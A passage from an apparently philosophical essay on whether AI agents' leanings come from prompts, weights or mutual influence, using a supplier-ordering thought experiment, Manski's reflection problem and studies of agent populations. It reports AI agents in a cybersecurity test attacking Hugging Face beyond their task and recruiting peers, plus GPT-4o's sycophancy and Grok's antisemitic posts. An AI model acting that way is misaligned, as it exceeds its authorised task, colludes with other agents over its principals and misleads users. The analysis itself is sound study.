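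The template seems to trigger the model's general disposition to follow instructions and to mask a disposition to compare prices, which the agents showed in the months before they began to favour the first supplier. One firm may say that its agents favour the first supplier, and another that its agents would compare prices if something weren't stopping them. Both descriptions may fit the same week's orders, but only the second predicts what the agents will do once the template is removed.

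In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis describes a thing that gains a disposition just as the stimulus arrives. Whoever applies the stimulus will see the response and may wrongly conclude that the thing had the disposition all along. If the trade directory contained a hidden instruction for software to order from the top of the page, an agent with no lean would acquire one by reading the directory, and a tester who used that directory to look for a lean would find one.

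The lean could also belong to the agent even if the template doesn't. Jennifer McKitrick argues in *The metaphysics of dispositions* that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing has them partly because of its surroundings. One of her examples is vulnerability. A castle becomes more vulnerable when its garrison leaves, although the castle itself hasn't changed. As Seungbae Park summarises her account, a disposition has a characteristic manifestation, circumstances in which the manifestation occurs, a true statement about what the object would do in those circumstances, and a name that marks it as a disposition. A disposition is extrinsic if a perfect duplicate of the object might lack it.

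An operator can make a perfect duplicate of a model by copying its weights to another server. If she leaves out the template, the copy will compare prices. So if the agent is the model alone, its lean towards the first supplier is extrinsic, because a perfect duplicate can lack it. If the agent includes the template, a perfect duplicate must include it too, and the lean is intrinsic.

Park disputes McKitrick's definition and examples, and names Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar as philosophers who hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. These philosophers could say that the model is only disposed to favour the first supplier *when told to*, and so is its duplicate. Both sides would predict the same orders. But McKitrick's view lets us call the lean the agent's own while admitting that a change in its surroundings would remove it. We already talk this way about people, as when we call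 a minister powerful even though we know she will be much less powerful after she leaves office.

### What sets a tendency up and what sets it off

Dretske's distinction between structuring and triggering causes, which Haslanger borrowed, helps show why the template is hard to place. In one of Dretske's examples, a terrorist plants a bomb in a general's car, and it explodes days later when the general turns the key. Turning the key is the triggering cause, and planting the bomb is the structuring cause because it explains why turning the key detonated a bomb as well as starting the engine. We call the terrorist the killer, even though the general triggered the explosion.

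In (b), a request for toner and a page of suppliers trigger the order. The template is a structuring cause because it explains why they lead to an order from the first adequate supplier rather than the cheapest. But the template affects what the program buys only because the developer trained the model to follow system prompts. In this second explanation, training is the structuring cause and the template is the trigger.

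If *P* is the template, *L* the list and *O* an order from the first adequate supplier, the two tendencies are

L → O

P → (L → O)

The template gives the agents the first tendency, which lasts as long as the template does, and the arrival of a list triggers it. Training gives them the second, which lasts as long as the weights do, and installing the template triggers it. People who disagree about whether the template causes the agents' disposition or only triggers it may have different tendencies in mind.

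In (c), the developer replaced the weights on Monday night. The update triggered no orders by itself, but it is a structuring cause because it changed how the agents would respond to a list of suppliers on Tuesday. It is not a mask. A template leaves the disposition to compare prices in place, and the agents act on it again once the template is removed, whereas the new weights may not contain that disposition at all.

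It is therefore odd to describe the update as a pressure on the agents. A pressure acts on something that would otherwise have behaved differently, and if new weights make a new agent, Tuesday's agent never behaved in any other way. Somebody who counts agents by lineage or by thread can say that the old agent survived. Even then, the update is less like pressure than like a drug that changes a man's tastes while he sleeps. (If the developer had changed only its own standing instructions on Monday night, (c) would be a case like (b), with the developer in the consultant's place.)

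### Acting on somebody else's desire

Pettit could accept all this. He thinks that people act on their own beliefs and desires, and that a request can influence them by giving them a reason. Paprzycka challenges this in *Kolektywizm w poziomie* (2013), the Polish translation of a 1998 paper. She argues that a person can act on another person's desire without acting on any desire of her own.

Jan lends his boss his car because he wants to win the boss's favour. He acts on the boss's wish, but only because doing so serves a wish of his own. A woman reading on a park bench moves over a little when somebody asks her to, hardly looking up. The natural explanation is that somebody asked her, and it isn't obvious that she had any desire to fulfil the request.

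An individualist will answer that if she hadn't wanted to move, she wouldn't have moved. Paprzycka points out that "she didn't want to move" can mean either that she had no desire to move or that she had a desire to stay. If the stranger had looked threatening, she would have wanted to stay, and might have done so. This shows that a contrary desire can prevent the action, but not that the action needs a desire in its favour. People often explain such favours by saying "I didn't mind", which means only that they had no objection.

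Pettit and Michael Smith argue that desires can operate in the background, without the person thinking about them. Paprzycka asks why we should assume such a desire exists. She gives the example of a bus passenger who really doesn't care where she stands and moves along when another passenger asks. If we assume a hidden desire even in her case, we are close to saying that everyone always has a desire about everything.

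Paprzycka also criticises what Pettit says about obedience. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, people followed orders to give a man what they believed were deadly electric shocks, although they thought it wrong to hurt him. Pettit replies that explanations by belief and desire hold in normal conditions, and that Milgram's laboratory was not normal. Paprzycka finds this less convincing for the everyday routines that the sociologist Erving Goffman described, in which people do what the situation requires even when this conflicts with their own desires. A theory that treats every case that doesn't fit it as abnormal risks becoming empty. She doesn't claim to have proved her alternative, only that it is coherent and that Pettit has not ruled it out.

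A purchasing agent working from the consultant's template seems similar to the bus passenger. We have no evidence that it cares which supplier it uses, and it follows the template's instruction to stop at the first adequate one. Its task is to buy well, which might count as caring, but the firm gave it that task, so the desire to buy well may be the firm's. Paprzycka distinguishes her position from the more extreme view that people normally act on others' desires and mostly only seem to act on their own. Although hard to believe of people, that view might be nearly true of purchasing agents.

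The obvious reply is that the agent is acting on its own standing disposition to follow instructions. This reply is stronger for language models than for bus passengers, because there is independent evidence that the models have such a disposition. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, and may respond to an instruction by writing more instructions. Later training makes it follow instructions, including ones that nobody used in training. It also tries another method when the first one fails, and refuses some requests. An interpretivist could reasonably call this a quasi-desire to do what people ask.

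But a desire to do what people ask has little content until somebody asks for something. If the consultant had written "stop at the last supplier", the same quasi-desire would have led the agents to order from the last supplier instead. It explains why the agents obey, but explaining why they buy from the first supplier requires mentioning what the consultant wanted. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition also suggests that other people's wishes have a large influence, since an emphatic prompt improved the models' work and the models' own favourite outcomes did not.

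Even if Paprzycka is right, the template need not override anything in Pettit's sense, because an agent with no view about suppliers has no reasons for it to override. The harder case for Pettit is an agent that works out that the fifth supplier is cheaper, writes this down, and still orders from the first because of the template. This resembles Milgram's experiments, and Allan Gibbard calls such cases social akrasia, by analogy with weakness of will, because the person gives in to somebody else against her own judgement.

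### When an update made ChatGPT a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

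OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The usual evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

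This is much like version (c), and OpenAI traced the cause to training. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The new prompt could at most mask the disposition, because the same weights kept running until the older version replaced them.

### What xAI blamed for Grok's posts

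Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the surrounding code late on 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, and they stayed there for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see what changed, and identified three lines as the cause. They told Grok to speak bluntly without worrying about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

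xAI blamed the instructions, not the model. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it emphasised that the update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". xAI also said that the instructions had steered Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances". In effect, xAI was saying that the instructions masked good dispositions that Grok had all along.

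The explanation is plausible but incomplete. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content must have come from elsewhere, such as the extremist posts whose tone Grok was matching, or the weights. According to The Decoder, the prompt also included a warning against blindly following mainstream opinion or the media. Musk's emphasis was different on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Excessive compliance sounds like a disposition of the model, even if a line in the prompt brought it out.

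Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's training, in which she included its instructions, and the material it aggregates had probably both contributed to such posts. She also reported that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The outdated code may therefore have reinforced behaviour that xAI had recently asked for.

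According to xAI, its experiments varied the wording of Grok's instructions. Such experiments can show that certain lines affected what Grok said, but they can't rule out that the model made a difference too. To test that, xAI would have had to give the same lines to other models and see whether they also praised Hitler.

An earlier incident is easier to trace to a prompt. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement published by VentureBeat that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company later blamed a rogue employee. Here the instruction seems to have supplied the content of the replies as well as their tone.

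A week after the July posts, xAI described a problem with its new model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". But a model that thinks for itself because its prompt requires it to is independent only in a limited sense. The tendency to look up its owner's opinions was probably still in the weights, masked by the new line.

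In 2026 OpenAI similarly masked Codex's habit of talking about goblins by instructing it not to. If that habit did spread from a personality setting into the weights, then an outside instruction can become part of the model.

### Testing the purchasing agents

A firm that wants to know why its agents favour the first supplier can remove the template and repeat the same purchases in new threads. In old threads, the agents may just continue the pattern of earlier orders from that supplier. If the preference disappears, the template made a difference. But the weights may have contributed too, so ideally the test would vary both.

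Suppose the template and Monday night's update both affected the agents, which ordered from the first supplier at these invented rates when a later one was cheaper.

| | Without the template | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's weights | 5% | 60% |
| Tuesday's weights | 20% | 95% |

The rate starts at 5%. The template alone adds 55 percentage points, and the update alone adds 15. Together they add 90, so 20 points appear only when both are present, and we can't credit those to either cause alone. A firm that tested only Tuesday's weights would see the rate fall from 95% to 20% when it removed the template, and might blame the template for all 75 points. If the developer has withdrawn Monday's weights, the firm can't run the tests that would correct this.

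The firm can also check whether the agent can decline or question the instruction. Compliance proves little if the agent has no reason to object, since Paprzycka's bus passenger also complies. The firm should therefore give the agent a reason, for example by having the first supplier meet every requirement at ten times the usual price. To make the test fair, it should also give the agent a way to raise the problem, such as a message to a manager. A human clerk would probably call someone before ordering. If the agent raises the problem too, it is weighing the template against other reasons. If it notices the price and still orders every time, the template is acting more like a pressure. xAI described a failure of this kind when it said that Grok had prioritised matching earlier posts in a thread over refusing unsavoury requests.

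The last check is whether the behaviour carries over to tasks that the instruction doesn't cover. A template about suppliers gives an agent no reason to prefer the first hotel on a page or the first job application in a pile. If the agent prefers these too, the preference may come from the weights. But a system prompt is present in every conversation, so its effects can spread as widely as those of the weights. Grok, for example, brought up South Africa in reply to all sorts of questions, and xAI traced that to a prompt. The firm should therefore repeat the hotel and job application tasks without the template, and if the agent still favours the first option, the template can't be the reason.

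## How can shared training be told apart from influence between agents?

Testing agents one at a time will not show whether they copied one another, as they did in version (d) of the supplier story. From outside, (d) looks much like (a), in which a reward in training put the preference into the weights. In both, a thousand agents favour the same supplier and will probably favour it again tomorrow. Social scientists face the same difficulty when they study classrooms and neighbourhoods, and the economist Charles Manski has explained why more data on behaviour doesn't remove it.

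### Three sources of likeness

*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) contrasts two hypotheses about why people in the same group tend to behave alike. One is an *endogenous effect*, in which group members influence one another, so each person becomes more likely to do something as more of the group do it. The other is a *correlated effect*, in which people act alike because they face similar surroundings or have similar traits.

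Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, gives the example of a teenager deciding whether to drop out of high school. She may leave because many of her classmates have left, which is influence. But she and her classmates may all leave because a nearby warehouse is hiring, or because families who care little about school tend to live in the same district. Manski also allows that her classmates' characteristics, such as their families' wealth, may affect her choice regardless of whether they drop out. An agent might likewise act differently if it learned that its trading partners were all copies of itself.

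The purchasing agents could influence one another through the shared board, respond alike to the directory in their surroundings, or share a preference that comes from their weights. Each cause needs a different remedy. Closing the board would help if the agents are copying one another, but would do little about a preference that comes from the weights. If the order of the directory is the cause, its owner could shuffle the list.

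### Why watching the agents is not enough

Manski calls the difficulty the reflection problem. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about mirrors sees a man and his reflection move together. The observer can't tell whether the reflection makes the man move, the man makes the reflection move, or something else moves both. Watching for longer won't help, because the observer needs to know something about optics and about people.

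A simplified version of Manski's model shows the problem in numbers. Let *y* be an agent's lean towards the first supplier, in percentage points above what an unbiased buyer would show, and let *m* be the average lean in its group. Suppose that

y = a + βm

where *a* is the lean the agent would have without the others and β is the strength of the group's pull. If the agents are copies in the same surroundings, they all have the same lean, so *m* equals *y*. As long as β is less than 1, it follows that

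y = a / (1 − β)

Suppose the lean is 20 points. The agents may have *a* = 20 and β = 0, which means no influence. Or they may have *a* = 5 and β = 0.75, since 5 / (1 − 0.75) is also 20, in which case contact has raised a lean of 5 points to 20. Another million orders would measure the lean more exactly but would not show how much of it came from influence.

Manski proves more generally that data on behaviour can't show how strongly a group's members influence each other if membership fixes the traits that affect behaviour, or if those traits are unrelated to membership. Human groups often lie between these extremes. Classmates, for example, differ in ability and home life, but less than strangers do. Copies of one model are at the first extreme, so they are even harder to study by observation than classmates.

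He also shows that researchers can't work out people's reference groups from their behaviour. A teenager's reference group, for example, may be her class, her street or her cousins. Agents are easier to study in this respect, because an operator's logs can record which agent read which post.

Timing also helps to some extent, because an update can change every agent overnight, while a fashion usually spreads from a few agents to many. Ferrarotti and colleagues suggest measuring transfer entropy, which is how much better one agent's next step can be predicted from its own past and another agent's past behaviour than from its own past alone. But if one agent checks the directory at nine and another at ten, the first agent's orders will help predict the second's even if the two never communicate. A developer may also release an update in stages, which would look like a spreading fashion.

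Manski thought the reflection problem explained why economists and sociologists had long disagreed about social influence. Many economists regarded most supposed cases of it as spurious, while sociologists treated it as fundamental, and the available data on behaviour couldn't refute either view.

### What an experimenter can change

Besides records of behaviour, Manski lists two kinds of evidence: what people say about their reasons, and experiments that assign people to groups at random. Nobody can send the same teenager to two schools and compare the results, but an operator can do nearly that with agents by starting two copies from one record and placing them among different agents. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that researchers can also replay an interaction with a changed prompt to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

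Their formal picture helps show what to change. In their equation for an agent's next state *h*, the function *f* combines what the agent observes, *e*, with what reaches it from the others, *d*. A second equation describes the exchange between agents:

( d₁(t+1), …, dₙ(t+1) ) = φₜ( h₁(t), …, hₙ(t) )

The function φ takes the present states of all the agents and determines what each one receives. Agents with shared traits have the same *f*, agents in shared surroundings have the same *e*, and influence works through φ. An experimenter can therefore change *f* by swapping the model, *e* by shuffling the directory, and φ by closing the board.

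Ferrarotti and colleagues call their approach interactionist because it studies how an agent's own traits combine with its situation. In older research on groups of learning machines, the agents usually began with no knowledge and learned their social habits from interaction. A language model starts with habits from human writing and later training, so an explanation of a group's behavior has to include both *f* and φ.

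Since the weights stay fixed, what an agent picks up from the others is only in its record and may disappear when it starts a new one. The firm can therefore test a purchasing agent that favours the first supplier by giving it the same task in a new thread, without the board. A preference that came from training will remain, while one that came from the board should disappear, unless the software copies old notes into the new record.

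A larger experiment has to deal with interference, which occurs when a change to one agent affects others. If only half the agents in a group can read the board, they may still affect the other half, for example by buying up the cheap toner. A safer design gives the board to some whole groups and withholds it from others.

### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose a directory lists ten equally good suppliers, and a researcher sets up many groups of 25 purchasing agents. In some groups all the agents run on one model, and in others five agents run on each of five models. Some groups of each kind share a board, while agents in the rest work in isolation. The researcher then measures what percentage of pairs in each group choose the same supplier. If the agents chose at random, about 10% of pairs would match.

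The invented results below show what to expect from different causes.

| Cause of the likeness | Alone, one model | Alone, five models | In contact, one model | In contact, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Influence | 10% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Shared surroundings | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Training and influence together | 30% | 13% | 90% | 40% |

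If training is the cause, contact between agents doesn't affect how often they agree, but agreement falls when the group mixes models. It falls to 20% rather than 10% because a sixth of the pairs in a mixed group still share a model. If influence is the cause, agents agree only when they are in contact, however many models the group uses.

When all four figures are high, the cause must be something that every agent has in common. It may be the directory or it may be training. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so models from different companies can have the same leanings and even make the same mistakes. Giving each agent its own shuffled copy of the directory would help the researcher tell which it is.

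The last row is probably the most realistic. Contact adds 60 points to agreement among agents on the same model, but only 27 in the mixed groups. Agents on the same model may find one another's recommendations more persuasive, or contact may magnify a slight preference they already share.

To see whether contact magnifies a shared preference, the researcher can compare agents from different groups. If influence is the only cause, each group may settle on a different supplier, so agents from different groups will agree only about 10% of the time. If training is the only cause, they will agree as often as agents in the same group. Suppose that single-model agents agree 30% of the time when they work alone, but agents from two separate groups, each with its own board, agree 55% of the time. The groups exchanged no messages, so neither can have influenced the other. The agents probably began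 with a slight shared preference, which contact strengthened in each group separately.

The researcher should also give some groups a board whose posts recommend a randomly chosen supplier, because the extra text could affect agents whatever it recommends. If the agents follow the recommendations, the posts have influenced them. If they drift towards the first supplier even when the posts recommend the eighth, the extra text may be bringing out a preference already in the weights.

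### A game with ten letters

Several of these possibilities arise in an experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024). *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* had populations of 24 agents play a naming game, and all the agents in a population ran on the same model. The program repeatedly drew two agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, each agent gained 100 points. Otherwise, each lost 50. An agent could see the choices and scores from its last five games. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a population.

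At first the agents rarely matched, but by about the fifteenth round the populations on three of the four models had each settled on a single letter. Those on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, although the scoring rewarded an agent only for matching its current partner.

Which letters won reveals more than the fact that the agents agreed. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on A, because the agents shared a preference for it from the start and single agents overwhelmingly chose it on their first move. With ten letters that did not include A, agents running on Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable preference on their first move. Different populations then settled on different letters, as one would expect if the agents influenced each other, but some letters won more often than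 others. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and conclude that a population can have a bias that its members lack.

They traced its origin in games with only two letters, Q and M. Agents on Llama 3.1 chose M on 50.8% of their first moves, which is consistent with no preference. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's. The choices were still balanced on the second move, but on the third the agents chose M 56.3% of the time. Because experience made M more common, later agents were more likely to meet it and match on it, and the agents tended to settle on M.

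The preference for M is clearest after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M in 84.8% of these cases, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45.1%. If the model treated the two letters alike, these figures would be the same. If we count the eight likely histories by the third move equally, these two account for nearly four-fifths of the lean towards M.

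So the single agents did have a bias, but it did not show on the first move. They were disposed to favour M after certain experiences, and a researcher could find this by showing one isolated agent each history in turn. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) relies on this. It replaces the live models with the probabilities of choosing each word given what an agent remembers, and reports that the resulting simulations closely match populations of real models. No agent here departs from its own dispositions, so interaction does not override them in Pettit's sense, although Ferrarotti and colleagues write that it can override individual characteristics.

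Interaction was still necessary, because it gave the agents the histories that brought out the bias. A developer who tested only first moves would have concluded that the model was unbiased. If the purchasing agents had a similar bias, it might appear only after they had mixed experiences with suppliers, and not in a check of their first order.

The best evidence of influence comes from a further experiment. Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other one. With enough of these committed agents, all the others switched. In experiments with people, the share needed was about 25% of the group. Among the agents, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (a single agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama 2, and it depended on which letter the population had started with. The researchers had changed only what some agents played, so that change must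 have caused the others to switch. But the large difference between the models shows that training strongly affected how easily the agents switched.

### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions arose spontaneously. One of their objections is that, under the simulation's rules, agents that have matched keep only the matching letter, so a letter that has succeeded once is more likely to succeed again. They find it trivial that the agents go on choosing it.

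Their main objection is that the models may already have known how such games end. Researchers have studied coordination games for decades, and their papers are probably in the training data. Barrie and Törnberg described the rules to 14 models and asked each of them, ten times, what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how play would converge. Most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting the eventual convergence, but many predicted that too. The agents may therefore have been reproducing what they had read, and nobody could tell from their moves alone whether they were. In terms of the two-by-two experiment, an apparent effect of contact would then be an effect of shared training.

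Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the rule of keeping a successful letter is standard in naming games and works only within pairs. If one pair settles on K and another on T, the rule can make it harder for the whole population to agree.

They also asked several models, five times each, whether the game was against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. When Barrie and Törnberg's models predicted "global" convergence, the predictions seem to have referred to the two players settling on one choice. A model that followed its own advice to keep its first successful letter for the rest of the game would have prevented agreement in the population. The agents reached agreement because they gave up a letter when they met a partner who used another one.

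The populations switched conventions when committed agents were present, which also counts against the objection. A model that was only reproducing the textbook outcome should have kept to an established convention, because that is the textbook advice. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents. The favoured letters also varied between models, and the same letter did not win every time.

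The reply is convincing about influence. The letters are interchangeable in the game, so knowing how coordination games work doesn't tell an agent to choose T. If an agent changes from K to T after meeting a partner who chose T, the partner has influenced it. It is less clear that the conventions were spontaneous, because the agents may have learned from accounts of such games that they should adopt a partner's choice. Even then, an agent would have to see its partner's choice to know which letter to adopt. Barrie and Törnberg mention that economics students are more likely than other people to reach an equilibrium in coordination games, but this doesn't show that the students ignore one another's choices.

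Barrie and Törnberg want an entirely new game to rule out prior knowledge, though they admit that an interesting one would be hard to invent. Flint Ashery and colleagues agree that contamination is a serious problem for this kind of research. A simpler limitation is that agents in the game are rewarded for matching and told to examine the history closely. The experiment therefore shows that agents on these models, all now old, could influence one another when the task gave them a reason to, but not how much agents do so without a reward.

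### Two million agents on a social network

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents write posts, comment on them and vote. Li, Li and Zhou studied it in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), after more than two million agents had registered. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from sustained interaction rather than from the agent's own drift or outside events. To look for it, they turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

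The average post soon changed little from day to day, but individual posts still differed greatly. The researchers then compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts. Most agents had changed little, and the most active had changed least. Those that did change moved in different directions, and were as likely to move away from the network's average as towards it.

The researchers also ran two tests that measured influence more directly. In one, they tested whether agents respond to votes. They took ten posts by an agent, picked out the most and least popular, and checked whether its next ten posts were more like the popular ones. When they repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled votes, the results were almost the same.

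The other test was about comments. When an agent commented on a post, the researchers compared that post with the twenty posts the agent had written before the comment and the twenty it wrote afterwards:

influence = similarity after − similarity before

Suppose the similarity rises from 0.30 to 0.36. The comment may have changed the agent, or everyone may have been discussing the same news that week. To distinguish these, the researchers made the same calculation for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. If similarity to those posts also rises by 0.06, the comment explains none of the rise. In the real data, the average change was about zero, and the results for posts with and without the agent's comment largely overlapped.

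Li and colleagues call this interaction without influence. The network also had no lasting leaders, and when the researchers asked the agents to name influential accounts, the agents did not agree and gave some invented references. The researchers suggest that an agent's model or initial prompt determines what it posts. That is plausible, but their main evidence is that they found no sign of influence. Testing it would require comparing agents on different models and with different prompts, as in the two-by-two experiment.

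Their tests could also miss some kinds of influence, because an embedding mostly captures what a text is about. If a purchasing agent read on Moltbook that the first supplier was excellent, it might change all its orders but keep posting about toner as before. An agent also can't respond later to a comment that its software left out of its record. So the study gives good evidence that conversations on Moltbook did not change what agents usually wrote about, but weaker evidence that they had no effect.

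Another study of the same network, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), followed 148,000 agents through the network's first month and found more signs of influence. It reports that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most successful post, and that their later posts fitted their stated interests less well. Early conflict in a discussion made later conflict more likely. In 130 of the 189 larger forums, at least some posts followed a recognisable pattern, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a local norm.

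The two studies could both be right, because votes may affect how often an agent posts without affecting what it posts about. Feng and colleagues also found very little conversation. Nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments, and only 2.9% of relationships between agents were reciprocal.

Manski's problem applies again to the local norms. About 86% of the agents took part in only one forum. If people give agents similar instructions and those agents join the same forum, their posts will look alike even if the agents never read one another. An argument may also continue because its subject is provocative rather than because one angry comment leads to the next.

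A craze for a trading system called mbc-20 shows how hard the causes are to separate. Agents create tokens in this system by posting a short piece of code in a fixed format. On 9 February 2026, they published 356,389 of these posts, 96% of everything on Moltbook that day. Agents may have copied the format from each other, or thousands of owners may have heard about the tokens and told their agents to create some. The posts would look the same in either case. The complaints that followed are better evidence that agents respond to one another. Of 886 posts that discussed the craze in forums devoted to other things, 305 objected to it.

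Human owners could affect the results of both studies. People set up the agents, although Li and colleagues write that there are no human users in the interaction loop. Feng and colleagues' data link 35% of the agents to an owner's account on X. An owner who keeps telling an agent to write about the same subject will make it seem unresponsive to the other agents. If many owners give the same new instruction in the same week, their agents will seem to have influenced one another. Neither the embeddings nor the vote counts can show whether a post was the owner's idea.

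### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

There is strong evidence that the agents influenced each other. The investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked and concluded that the agents joined in partly from "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one agent that recognised the attack was outside its task but continued, giving "peers doing it" as one of its reasons. Some agents recruited others and put considerable pressure on them to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit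 of the group. Written reasoning may leave out some of what influences an agent, but here it fits with what the agents did and the messages they had received.

Training probably contributed as well. The appeals would not have worked so well if an inclination to help peers had not already been common among the agents before recruiters approached them. METR also noticed that agents often understood very short messages immediately, and suggests that this may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. If so, their similarity made it easier for them to influence one another, as in the last row of the two-by-two table.

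The incident covers only one of that table's four conditions, the one in which similar agents are in contact. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so its findings leave open whether the inclination to help peers is specific to these models or common among capable agents. Researchers could find out more by showing the recruiters' messages to agents built on unrelated models, in a simulation with no real target, and counting how many agree to help.

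## What follows when copies of an agent choose and err alike?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could read one another's messages. In version (a) of the supplier story, where training put the lean into the weights, the purchasing agents' similarity causes trouble even if they never communicate. If a firm asks a second agent to check the first one's order, the second will probably approve it, because it has the same lean. How useful such a check is depends on how often agents make the same mistakes, which several recent studies have measured.

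### The same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair erred, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

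Models can easily agree more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are tempting, even to people. But that can't explain why some pairs agreed much more than others. Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

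Polling many models doesn't help much if they share a misconception. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but no one could have identified that model from the votes alone.

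Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If twenty firms ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a pool, about 20% got none. If all twenty firms used one model that always produced the same ranking, the figure would be 75%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of this agreement is error. But an applicant whom one model misjudges can't count on the next firm to judge them independently.

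### Likeness where no answer is wrong

Similarity is harder to measure in tasks that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. For answers from two different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

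Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request only with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Two advertisements for the same phone case share a subject and a format even if their ideas have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them already passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, but Kim and colleagues mention a study that did, in which Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

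When Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen newer models for a metaphor about time, 604 of the 750 answers compared it to a river and 123 compared it to a pickpocket. Answers about time were among the least varied of any topic they tried, and changing the prompt reliably made the models' answers more varied. At least part of the similarity is therefore a default that an operator can change without retraining the models.

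### A thousand agents, three opinions

Suppose *n* agents estimate the same price and a firm takes the average. Let each agent's error have variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The error of the average then has variance

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the agents were independent, *r* would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The effective number of independent judgements is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally good:

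nₑ = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If *r* is 0.3, a thousand agents count as 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. The first ten already count as 2.7, so the other 990 add about 0.6. The total stays below 1/*r* however many agents the firm adds.

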